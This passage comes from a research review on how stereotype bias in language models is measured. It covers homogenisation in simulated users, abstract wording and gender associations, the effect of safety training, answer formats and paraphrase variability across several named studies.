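The homogenisation rate also has a weakness as a measure of stereotyping. A forecaster who knows only someone's age and education often has no better guess than the group's typical answer. Guessing this way on every question would give a rate close to 100%, however sensible the guesses were. The differences between groups are better evidence, because a forecaster who repeated each group's typical answers would reproduce the real differences without enlarging them. Five models exaggerated the differences when given the profile (Llama-3.1-70B only slightly), and two did so after the conversation.

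Zhong and colleagues also shortened the career conversations for three models. GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one exchange, 81% after three and 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 79% with the profile to 62% after one exchange and 37% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's was still 73% after five. On average, the user's first message contained 71% of the demographic words in the whole conversation, so GPT-5.1's late drop probably came from the other material that accumulated. The different instructions for profiles and conversations can't easily explain the drop, since GPT-5.1's rate after a single exchange was about the same as with the profile.

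In a smaller test with 80 conversations between real people and chatbots, all four models gave answers further from the group averages than they did with profiles, and the difference was clear in three. This makes it less likely that the main result was a quirk of the simulated users. But Zhong and colleagues measured only distance from the group averages, which can't show whether the answers were closer to what those people believed.

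Adding true facts about a respondent didn't necessarily lower the homogenisation rate. When Zhong and colleagues expanded the profile with statements based on the respondent's real survey answers, such as that the user strongly valued family, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81% to 93%. They suggest that the statements acted as further signs of group membership, because values differ between groups. The model may also have become better at predicting individuals, but they report only the homogenisation rate for this test.

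### A person's own earlier answers

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) gave a model more direct evidence about real people. They showed 300 participants four images each from a set of abstract artworks and inkblots, and asked them to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. They then gave GPT-4o mini a participant's responses to three of the images and asked it to produce that person's responses to the fourth.

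The model's responses for different participants varied more than when it was given only a group label, such as "Republican", but less than real people's responses did. Its responses for two participants from different groups were almost as similar as those for two from the same group, which matched the lack of clear group differences among the real participants.

These results support the conclusion that the model underestimated how much individuals differ. This is narrower than Zhao and colleagues' interpretation, that stereotyping persists even when a model has individual data. The stereotyping appeared in a separate task, in which people and models predicted how members of a group would respond. Using GPT-4o mini's predictions, another run of the model could tell Republicans from Democrats 90% of the time, compared with 65% using people's predictions. For telling men from women, the figures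 were 85% and 75%.

The researchers didn't provide individual responses in that task, so the experiment can't show whether those responses would have reduced the stereotyping. In the task where they did provide them, there was little political or gender stereotyping to remove. When GPT-4o mini responded to the images given only a group label, the classifier was right about politics and gender 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

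### When one fact carries too much weight

Even a relevant fact in a profile can lead to stereotyping if the model gives it too much weight. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to predict real people's survey answers from a short profile. For the American survey, the profile included age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. One question was whether it is much better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. On this question, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's real answers and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

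The exaggeration was even greater for confidence in banks. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Across seven political categories, from most liberal to most conservative, the share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%.

Part of this exaggeration may come from asking for a single prediction. Suppose that half of a population is conservative and half is liberal, and that 60% of the conservatives and 40% of the liberals agree with a statement. Political views then explain 4% of the variation in their answers. A forecaster who knows only a person's politics and gives the most likely answer will predict that every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees. Political views explain 100% of the variation in these predictions, even though each prediction is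 the best available. The prompt encouraged such guesses by telling the model to predict one person's answer "based only on this profile".

Two other results suggest that this doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of each answer, because probabilities can reflect how much people in a group differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still exaggerated the influence of demographic features on the American survey, and by slightly more than when it gave single answers. A simple table of the most common answers among similar people also predicted answers at least as well as the models did. On questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models' single answers were right 17% to 25% of the time. On the American questions, the best model result equalled the table's 59%.

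Better models didn't solve the problem in this study, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The results apply to models that predict survey answers from short profiles, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed profiles would help.

### Relevant facts, irrelevant facts and hints

Whether a detail helps depends on what it adds to the judgment. Consider three facts that a probe might include about Anna, the manager from the earlier example:

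| Added fact | Relevance to her leadership | Information about her group |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone has left her team in six years | High | Almost none |
| She takes the 8:15 train to work | None | Almost none |
| She chairs a network for women engineers | Some | Her gender and profession |

The first fact should bring judgments of Anna closer to judgments of a man with the same record. Some difference could remain, because people stay in a team for many reasons, including a shortage of other jobs. A clearer fact, such as consistently high leadership ratings from her staff, would leave less room for a stereotype to affect the interpretation.

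The detail about the train is irrelevant, so it should not change a model's answer. If it does, the likely causes are that the prompt is longer, that the test of bias is less obvious, or that the detail gives an unintended social hint. An irrelevant fact is therefore a good control, because it shows how much of a change comes from the added text alone.

Anna's role in the women's network is harder to deal with because it shows leadership but also indicates her gender. If the prompt already identifies her as a woman, the role may draw more attention to her gender. In an anonymous prompt, it would reveal her gender, as the alumni networks of historically Black colleges revealed race in the hiring tests. Removing every such fact would also remove real achievements. A fairer comparison gives a man a similar role in another professional network, although the two networks may differ in prestige.

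A fact that is relevant on average can still be weak evidence about one person. Political views help predict attitudes to gender roles, but they leave about 90% of the variation unexplained. A model that treats political views as nearly decisive has replaced a stereotype about women or men with one about conservatives or liberals.

When people judge others, clear facts about the quality being judged reduce stereotyping the most. The same is probably true of models, but the studies here don't test it directly. Zhong and colleagues' conversations added mostly invented detail, and Chen and colleagues' profiles consisted of broad social categories. Zhao and colleagues used evidence about individuals, but in a task with little stereotyping to reduce. None of these studies varied how clear and relevant a fact was while keeping the person, the group label and the question the same.

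## Does abstract wording carry social associations of its own?

Abstract wording carries social associations, although the measured ones are weak. In English text, abstract words and phrases are slightly more associated with men than concrete ones are. People also tend to describe behaviour more abstractly when they expected it. Both findings matter for stereotype probes because adding detail to a probe nearly always changes its wording too.

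### From an act to a trait

Psychologists often measure how abstractly people describe behaviour with the Linguistic Category Model, which Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler published in 1988. It ranks descriptions by the type of word they use:

| Description | Type of word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She hit him | Verb for a visible act | 1 |
| She hurt him | Verb that interprets an act | 2 |
| She hates him | Verb for a state of mind | 3 |
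| She is aggressive | Adjective for a trait | 4 |

All four sentences could describe the same event. Anyone who was there could confirm the first. "Hurt" covers many acts, nobody can see hatred directly, and "aggressive" implies that she will do similar things to other people. A text's score is the average score of its verbs and adjectives about people, so a text with one "hit" and one "aggressive" scores 2.5.

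This scale measures something different from both concreteness and specificity. "Muscular" is an adjective and scores 4, although muscles are easy to see.

In the 1990s, Anne Maass and colleagues found that people describe behaviour more abstractly when it fits their expectations, a tendency now called linguistic expectancy bias. Someone who expects men to be aggressive might say "he is aggressive" after a man hits someone, but "she hit him" after a woman does the same. Only the first description implies that the act is typical of the person rather than a single event.

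*A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction* (Siegling, Eskritt and Delaney, 2014) describes an experiment in which people wrote about friends who had acted in ways typical or untypical of their sex. Readers more often attributed the typical behaviour to lasting traits, and the more abstract wording of those accounts helped explain why.

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses similar features to score how strongly a sentence conveys a stereotype. Its scheme records whether the sentence is about a whole group or one person, and whether it describes a lasting characteristic or a single situation. A probe about a group's general traits therefore has the form of a stereotype, whichever trait it names.

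### Does abstract wording affect readers?

In 2007, Geschke and colleagues found that concrete wording, such as "she works out regularly", gave readers a stronger impression of a trait than abstract wording, such as "she is athletic". German students read about Bruni, a 74-year-old grandmother who had completed an amateur triathlon. Those who read the concrete version thought she was more athletic and more likely to do other sports than those who read the abstract version. If abstract wording helps to spread stereotypes, we would expect the opposite result.

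Collins and Clément (2018), in *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions*, repeated the test with 133 Canadian students and added a control version with few details about Bruni. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated her athleticism compared with the general population at 5.44 after the concrete version, 5.55 after the abstract one and 4.71 after the control. Their belief that older people are unathletic was about the same in all three groups.

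The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Only about 50 students read each main version, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points in favour of the concrete wording to 0.5 points in favour of the abstract wording. The two versions were also very similar. Both gave the distances Bruni had covered and said she came 85th in just under two hours, so readers of the abstract version had concrete evidence too. An earlier experiment by Collins and Clément did find that abstract descriptions led to more stereotypical impressions, so the evidence about readers is mixed.

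### Do models show linguistic expectancy bias?

In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for linguistic expectancy bias in texts written by six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured abstraction in the models' outputs, so their study can't show whether abstract wording in a prompt changes a model's answer.

The study drew 710 pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "German" and "always on time", from Reddit comments in which people described a stereotype that was true of themselves. The models wrote a short text about a member of the group who had the stereotypical attribute, its negation ("not always on time") or an unrelated attribute ("hates mice"). They wrote as an ordinary AI assistant and as each of 11 personas, such as a conservative, a socialist or a baby boomer.

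To measure abstraction, the researchers averaged people's concreteness ratings for the words in each text, estimated how specific its nouns and adjectives were, and counted negations, which people use more when behaviour contradicts a stereotype. Linguistic expectancy bias would make the texts about stereotypical attributes the least concrete. The table gives the average concreteness of the assistant's texts on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

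| Model | Stereotypical | Negated | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.96 |

The table omits Llama 3.1 70B because its published figures are identical to those of the 8B model, which may be a copying error.

The differences were tiny. The largest was 0.10 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.52 in the original Reddit comments. The two Llama models wrote slightly more concretely about negated stereotypes, as the theory predicts, but all three Qwen models wrote slightly less concretely. Specificity hardly changed, and the models rarely used negations unless the prompt contained one.

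Giving a model a persona made little difference either. Its texts about millennials were about as abstract when it wrote as a millennial as when it wrote as a member of another generation. People, by contrast, tend to describe bad behaviour more abstractly when it comes from another group than from their own.

Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes. This goes further than their data support, because linguistic expectancy bias is a difference between descriptions of expected and unexpected behaviour, and they found almost no difference. A fairly abstract text about a German who hates mice doesn't necessarily stereotype Germans.

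Their measures may also have missed a real difference, because they averaged over most of the words in a text, while the theory concerns the words that describe the behaviour. The study had no human texts about negated or unrelated attributes, so we don't know whether the same measures would detect the bias in people.

A text can also stereotype a group through its content without being unusually abstract. When the researchers read 720 of the texts, they found recurring themes such as the resilience of marginalised groups.

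### Abstract words lean male

Guilbeault and Desikan studied the associations of the words themselves, using volunteers' concreteness ratings, from 1 to 5, for about 40,000 English words and 63,000 phrases. They measured each term's association with gender using 12 language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and an OpenAI model. They used the models only to turn each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the term in text.

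The gender direction is the average difference between the embeddings of the words in five pairs, such as "man" and "woman". A term leans male if its embedding points towards the male end of that direction. The table shows the correlation between leaning male and concreteness, averaged over the 12 models. A negative correlation means that more abstract terms tend to lean more male.

| Terms | Average correlation | Variation explained | Models with a negative correlation |
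|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | −0.174 | 3.0% | 12 of 12 |
| Single words | −0.085 | 0.7% | 11 of 12 |
| Phrases | −0.252 | 6.4% | 12 of 12 |

The 10% of terms that leaned most female had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the 10% that leaned most male. This gap of 0.59 points makes the pattern look stronger than the correlation does, because it compares only the two extremes.

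Abstract words differ from concrete ones in other ways that could explain the pattern, so Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for properties such as a word's frequency, length, pleasantness and part of speech, and the age at which people learn it. The controls hardly changed the association for single words, leaving it at −0.099, but cut the association for phrases by more than half, to −0.106. Both remaining associations are small but fairly consistent.

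Abstract words also lean more male than concrete ones within most topics. Among words for acts of communication, for example, the concrete words "crying" and "whisper" lean female, while the abstract words "justify" and "condone" lean male. The most abstract third of single words leaned more male than the most concrete third in 33 of 35 topics, although the difference was statistically clear in only 15.

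The result depends on which word pairs define gender, and a study that relied on one pair could have reached the opposite conclusion. In Dutch, five pairs together gave a correlation of −0.268, but the words for "man" and "woman" alone gave +0.239. Guilbeault and Desikan explain that Dutch speakers also use "man" as an informal form of address, which pulls slang towards the male end. Using several pairs reduces the effect of such secondary uses, and most combinations of pairs gave a negative correlation.

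### Verbs, adjectives and free associations

Among abstract words, verbs and adverbs lean male on average, but adjectives and nouns for events and states don't. Formanowicz, Roessel and colleagues (2017), in *Verbs as linguistic markers of agency*, found something similar in people. In three experiments with invented words, participants associated agency, which is stereotypically male, with verbs but not with adjectives or nouns.

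This complicates any prediction based on the Linguistic Category Model. Changing "she hit him" to "she is aggressive" makes the description more abstract on the model's scale, but it also replaces a verb with an adjective. Losing the verb could make the wording lean less male, while losing concreteness makes it lean more male. A test of the effect of abstraction should therefore compare verbs with verbs and adjectives with adjectives.

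Guilbeault and Desikan also analysed what people and three chatbot models wrote when asked for the first three words a cue brought to mind. Answers to more abstract cues tended to be more male-leaning. The average correlation between a cue's concreteness and the answers' male association was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral.

These results show that the pattern appears in chatbot-written text as well as in embeddings. However, they are not fully independent of the first finding, because models probably respond to an abstract cue with other abstract words. If a model responds to "justice" with "law" and "fairness", and the same embeddings place abstract words nearer the male end, the answers will lean male even if the model has no further tendency to associate the cue with men. Comparing equally concrete answers would help separate the two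 explanations.

### Who do people think is abstract?

People hold stereotypes about abstract thinking as well as about abstract words. *She sees the trees, he sees the forest* (Diekmann, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports six preregistered studies that tested whether people expect women to focus on details and men on the big picture. In the first, 229 participants tended to associate women's names with concrete terms and men's names with abstract ones. In the next three, participants described women as more concrete than men, including across 48 occupations.

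One of those studies, with 333 participants, found that people also described women as more abstract than men. The pattern within each sex was more consistent, with women described as more concrete than abstract and men as more abstract than concrete. The researchers found similar patterns in 549,059 LinkedIn recommendations. In the last study, these beliefs affected whether participants assigned detailed tasks to women or men.

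In a probe about leadership, "sees the big picture" and "checks every detail" may therefore each carry a gender stereotype of their own, in addition to describing a leader broadly or narrowly.

Siegling and colleagues found a similar difference in everyday speech. They asked 28 students to tell stories about a best friend and a romantic partner, one a man and the other a woman. The students described men more abstractly than women (2.57 compared with 2.38 on the four-point scale). Linguistic expectancy bias didn't explain the gap, because the stories about men were no more stereotypical than those about women.

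The researchers then removed names and other explicit signs of gender and asked 60 other students to guess whether each story was about a man or a woman. Readers were only slightly more likely to guess a man when a story was more abstract, and the correlation of 0.12 could be due to chance. Readers may therefore take little notice of abstract wording, even if speakers use it more for men.

Other research links abstraction with women. *Lady Liberty, Lady Justice and Lady Luck* reports that abstract nouns are more often grammatically feminine in seven of nine Indo-European languages. Cervone's *Abstract Feminine* describes two tests of how quickly people pair words with groups. In these tests, men associated abstract words with women and concrete words with men, but women did not.

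English nouns have no grammatical gender, so it can't affect them in this way. For languages such as Italian, the evidence conflicts, because Guilbeault and Desikan's smaller Italian, French and Portuguese word lists all show an association in the same direction as the English list. A researcher who translates a probe therefore can't assume that its abstract words will keep the same association.

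### How wording could change the score of a gender probe

These findings suggest that if abstract words are more associated with men, replacing them with concrete words could change a gender probe's score even if the model's stereotype stays the same. None of the studies tested this directly. The evidence concerns only gender, so it gives no reason to expect the same problem in probes about regions or castes.

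Abstract wording should make a model slightly more likely to choose a man for any trait. This would raise the stereotype score for traits that people usually associate with men, such as decisiveness, and lower it for traits they associate with women, such as kindness. If concrete wording lowered both scores, the association between abstract words and men couldn't explain the whole result.

Researchers could measure the effect with lists of abstract and concrete words that have no obvious connection with gender. For example, they could ask a model, in separate items, whether a man or a woman wrote an article about "proximity" and whether a man or a woman wrote one about "gravel". The two lists should have the same average frequency, length and pleasantness, and use the same part of speech.

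Suppose a model chooses a man for 54% of the abstract neutral items and 51% of the concrete ones. In a separate test of decisiveness, it chooses a man for 63% of the abstract items and 55% of the concrete ones. Abstract wording adds three points in the neutral test and eight in the decisiveness test, so an association between abstract wording and men could explain about three of the eight points, and the other five would need another explanation.

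The real effect may well be smaller than that. If two lists of single words differed in concreteness by two standard deviations, a large difference, the correlation of −0.085 implies that the abstract list would lean more male by only about 0.17 standard deviations. A random word from the abstract list would lean more male than a random word from the concrete list about 55% of the time. For phrases, the figures would be about 0.50 standard deviations and 64%, before any controls. None of these figures translates directly into a stereotype score, because a word's embedding is only indirect evidence of what a chatbot will choose.

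In a short test, the words chosen could matter more than how abstract they are. With ten randomly chosen words in each list, chance would typically produce a difference in male association of about 0.45 standard deviations, well over twice the expected effect for single words. Researchers should therefore check the gender association of every word and use long lists where they can.

The opposite-trait method of Stepanova and colleagues is another safeguard. Suppose a model's association between men and decisiveness is 0.10 regardless of wording, and abstract wording adds a further 0.05 in favour of men. The invented figures below compare "men" with "women", as the math example compared boys with girls.

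| | Abstract wording | Concrete wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Indecisive | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Decisive minus indecisive | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A researcher who used only the first row would conclude that concrete wording cut the bias by a third. The last row is the same in both columns, so the full method would show no change. The method works only if the wording for both traits is equally associated with men, so the researcher would also need to match "decisive" and "indecisive" for abstraction.

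## Why does the score change with the level of description?

No single explanation accounts for all the differences between general and detailed probes. Changes in answer format and wording can produce large differences by themselves. Safety training clearly affects how models answer open questions about bias, but there is less evidence that its effect differs between general and detailed questions. The table lists four explanations and what we should find if each is right.

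| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Safety training teaches models to decline or balance questions that look like bias tests, and general questions look most like them | General and detailed probes give similar results before safety training and different results after it |
| A short group label calls up a typical member of the group | Scattered details produce weaker stereotypes than a label, even in a model without safety training |
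| Ratings, forced choices and free text turn the same preference into different numbers | The difference disappears when both probes use the same format |
| Any rewording changes the score | The difference is no larger than that between paraphrases at one level |

### Models before and after safety training

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on prompts that linked "black" with bad traits, guilt and weapons. In direct prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In indirect prompts, it had to pair the words itself. The researchers matched the two kinds of prompt for length, word order and content.

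| Stereotypical answers | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect prompts | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training removed most of the bias on direct prompts but increased it on indirect prompts. The safety-training explanation predicts only the first result. Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model interpreted "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts as colours, so the prompts didn't trigger its safety training. When they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the bias score fell to 38.5%, below the neutral point. When they stated that the words were colours, it was 93.6%.

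If the model treated "black" as a colour, however, the 91.4% is poor evidence of hidden racial bias. The model may have learned the association from the many English phrases in which "black" means something bad, such as "black mark". The same ambiguity could explain why GPT-4's association score in the study by Bai and colleagues was almost 1 with "black" and "white" but about 0 with surnames.

Part of the fall to 8.1% in the direct result could come from models learning to follow instructions. Base models haven't learned to answer questions, so one that agrees about half the time may be close to guessing.

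*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of safety training better. The researchers trained two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on examples of harmless and harmful answers, and gave them two tests every 100 steps. One measured agreement with stereotypical statements. The other measured bias indirectly, by having the model fill two blanks, as in "___ is good as ___ is bad", from a shuffled list of ten words, five for each group. Agreement with the stereotypical statements fell almost to zero, while bias on the indirect test stayed within a fixed range.

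In their tests of base models, direct bias fell and indirect bias rose as the models grew, reaching 0.03 and 0.72 respectively at 405 billion parameters. These models had no safety training, so something else must have lowered the direct score. The models may have learned from ordinary text that people usually reject stereotyped statements. The post-trained version of the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 0.21 on the direct test, higher than the base model.

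The indirect scores are also less uniform than the averages suggest. Random choices would match the stereotype about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and a model that always picked one word from each group, in random order, would match it half the time. The six chatbots that Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested scored between 0.73 and 1.00 for gender and occupation, which is clear stereotyping. Their scores for race, between 0.27 and 0.46, do not show clear stereotyping.

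If safety training mainly changes how models answer questions, it should have little effect on tests that don't ask any. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training and then stayed about level, including through post-training. Across three families of small models, post-training changed the strength of stereotypes about professions by between −8.9% and +14.1%, and slightly weakened those about race.

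Kumar and colleagues found that two versions of Grok 4.1 rarely refused and averaged more than 0.82 across all tasks. They attribute this to weaker safety training. But models from different companies differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after training.

Together, these studies support the idea that safety training suppresses agreement with openly stated stereotypes but leaves many associations in place. None of them varied how general or detailed the question was, so they can't show whether a general question looks more like a test than a detailed one. That claim is plausible, but it fits the hiring results poorly. The Meta text produced gaps in favour of Black candidates, so the added detail didn't simply uncover an old stereotype that safety training had hidden.

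### Does a label call up a typical member?

Lutz and colleagues suggest why a label might have a stronger effect than a name. Training texts may mention "Hispanic woman" close to claims about Hispanic women in general, whereas "Ms. Garcia" appears in texts about particular people. Yahia and colleagues found some support for this mechanism. The more often a group appeared with a stereotypical word rather than its opposite in samples of the training text, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotype. This correlation was absent before training and statistically clear by step 2,000.

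Homogenisation fell when Zhong and colleagues replaced profiles with conversations, which also fits this explanation. The dialect experiment by Hofmann and colleagues does not fit it, because a few sentences of African American English produced far worse stereotypes than the group's label did. A cue can evidently call up a stereotype without naming the group.

A model may also fail to represent the group that a detailed label names. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models predict how groups of Americans would answer opinion surveys, and compared the predictions with real answers. Each group had one, two or three labels, such as "Black", "Republican" or both.

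The researchers inferred from each model's mistakes which labels it had used. Suppose a model makes one characteristic error about Black respondents and another about Republicans. If it combines the labels, its error about Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two errors. If it ignores one label, its error should resemble the error for the other label alone.

A single label explained the error better in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. That figure needs a benchmark, because noise lets the single label win some comparisons by luck. In simulations based on GPT-4o mini's own errors, the single label won 40.3% of the time when the model truly combined both labels, and 84.3% when it used only one. GPT-4o mini's actual figure was 78.4%, so its position between the two was

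(78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) ≈ 0.87

or 87% of the way to ignoring one label completely. A third label added almost nothing. A probe about "Black women over sixty" may therefore measure little more than the model's view of women or of older people.

When dropping labels, five models kept gender 12.5 percentage points too often and race 9.5 points too rarely, compared with how much each label mattered in the real surveys. Safety training doesn't seem to be the main cause in Llama 3.1 8B, because the base version already kept race 10.8 points too rarely and post-training changed this by only 0.6 points. Mistral 7B gave a similar result. The cause could be different in the closed models, whose developers don't publish the base versions.

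When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked each model to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the possible answers, the resulting answers were more spread out than real people's. This goes against the idea of a typical member, because a model that represented a group by one typical member would be expected to concentrate them on a few answers. But when Zhong and colleagues asked for one respondent's answers at a time, most models' answers varied less within groups than people's did. Whether a model seems to treat a group as uniform may therefore depend on how researchers ask.

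### How the format turns a preference into a number

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, compared ratings with forced choices for 98 social groups. When Llama 3.3 70B rated the groups directly, more than a third received exactly the same warmth score. Forced choices separated them more finely. The researchers analysed the choices with a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group has a hidden score *u* and that judgments of the group vary randomly around it with standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing group *i* over group *j* is then

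Φ((*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. Suppose that two groups have hidden scores of 4.1 and 3.9 on a five-point scale. In whole-number ratings, both typically get a 4 and the gap vanishes. If σ is 0.1 for both groups, the model chooses the first group 92% of the time. If σ is 0.5, it does so 61% of the time. The preference is 0.2 points throughout, but a researcher could report no bias, mild bias or near-total bias.

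This explains how Claude-Sonnet-5 could give even ratings but make uneven choices, even if its underlying assessment of each region stayed the same. The explanation is consistent with the earlier calculation of the largest possible spread. The fitted scores also predicted choices that Wu and colleagues had not used to fit them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions were correct for about 95% of competence choices and 96% of warmth choices. Wu and colleagues also report a wider spread for the fitted scores, but this is weaker evidence because they rescaled those scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

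A model can also appear neutral because it uses only a small part of a rating scale. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a test in which models rated places from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as how smart the residents are. GPT-6 Luna had a bias score close to zero because nearly all its ratings were around 5.0. But its ratings for intelligence tended to be lower where infant mortality was higher, which matches a familiar stereotype about poor places. This pattern appeared under every wording tried except one with a reversed scale.

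Measured bias can also change when a model reasons before it answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that reasoning generally lowered bias on BBQ's questions and raised it on DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people. A study that added reasoning along with detail could therefore find more or less bias, depending on the test.

Format can't explain every change. Karvonen and Marks asked for the same yes-or-no answer with and without the Meta text, and the racial gaps still grew. The ranking of regions in the Chinese study also changed between tasks, even though all of them used forced choices.

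### How much any rewording changes the score

Adding detail always means rewording the probe, so we need to know how much scores vary when only the wording changes. In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote formal and informal versions of CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Three people checked that each version kept its original meaning. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 is neutral. On the original wording, the eight models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, had average scores between 58.7 and 68.3.

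| Change to the sentences | Change in a model's average score (points) |
|---|---|
| More informal wording | −8.3 to −4.1 |
| More formal wording | −7.8 to −1.7 |
| A neutral opening, such as "It's worth noting that:" | −1.8 to +1.0 |
| An exclamation mark at the end | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| An opening such as "Know what?" | −0.8 to +2.8 |

Informal wording lowered LLaMA-2-13B's score from 67.2 to 58.9, almost halving its distance from the neutral score. Zhao, Fang and colleagues emphasise the effect of informality, but formal wording also lowered every model's score. The cause may therefore be the rewriting itself, which another AI model did, rather than the level of formality.

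Scores for individual categories moved much further. In OPT-2.7B, formal wording lowered bias about appearance by 27.6 points, and in OPT-6.7B, the phrase "It's worth noting that:" raised bias about sexual orientation by 14.3 points. These categories are small. Appearance has only 63 pairs, so a 27.6-point shift means about 17 pairs changed. Yahia and colleagues found that the appearance score is unstable even when the wording stays the same. Ten copies of one model, trained identically except for the random seed, differed by up to 19.4 points on appearance but only 3.9 overall.

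Rewording can also change which model looks fairest. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) varied the instructions, the worked examples and the requests to avoid bias, and found that the ranking of models changed with the prompt. Some prompts that reduced bias also made the models worse at the task. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, where 0 is neutral. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although the researchers ran most of the tests with the second wording through different software.

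*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that, across 22 versions of the prompt, GLM 4.7 Flash's most biased score in one BBQ category was 57 times its least biased one. A ratio like this can be huge simply because the smallest score is close to zero. The study also found that the direction of bias reversed in several categories, which is more worrying.

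Some of this variation is random, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. *BiAxisBias* (2026) separates this randomness from the effect of wording. When researchers asked each question in three different wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% when they repeated one wording three times. So more than half of the apparent effect of wording was randomness. Even so, the models' overall scores varied by 5 to 14 points across five wordings.

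A baseline of this kind can change which model looks more biased. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre workers. Changing details linked to identity altered 5.41% of Claude Sonnet 4's judgments and 10.88% of DeepSeek-R1's. Rerunning the test unchanged altered 1.33% of Claude's judgments and 9.00% of DeepSeek's. Subtracting these baselines leaves about 4.1 points for Claude and 1.9 for DeepSeek, so the identity details had a larger effect on Claude.

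The same logic applies to detail. Suppose that researchers write five paraphrases of a general probe and five of a detailed one, and get these stereotype scores:

| | Scores for the five paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|
| General | 55, 58, 58, 61, 63 | 59 |
| Detailed | 64, 66, 69, 70, 71 | 68 |

The average scores at the two levels differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance variation between paraphrases is an unlikely explanation. A study with only one wording per level could have found a difference of anywhere from 1 to 16 points. A 9-point difference would mean little in such a study, because two paraphrases of the general probe differ by 8 points.

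Some results pass this kind of test. In *Seeing Is Locating*, the correlation between infant mortality and another model's ratings of intelligence stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 across all wordings and scales when the prompts gave place names, and between −0.72 and −0.76 when they gave map coordinates. The ranges don't overlap, so switching from names to coordinates had a larger effect than rewording. Most comparisons of general and detailed probes don't include enough paraphrases for this check.

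### A study that varied detail step by step

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers could vary detail more systematically. The team studied cognitive biases, common errors of judgment such as overestimating the danger of flying after hearing about an emergency landing. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios. The team made 25 versions of each by changing specifics such as jobs and numbers, then wrote every version at five levels of detail. They ran the resulting 27,500 prompts on 45 models.

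More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased one, overattribution, by up to 8.8%. Overattribution means explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of the situation, as when an interviewer decides that an irritable candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. This matters for stereotype probes because they often ask for a judgment of someone's character. Detail may improve a model's estimate of a risk and still make it more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to their character.

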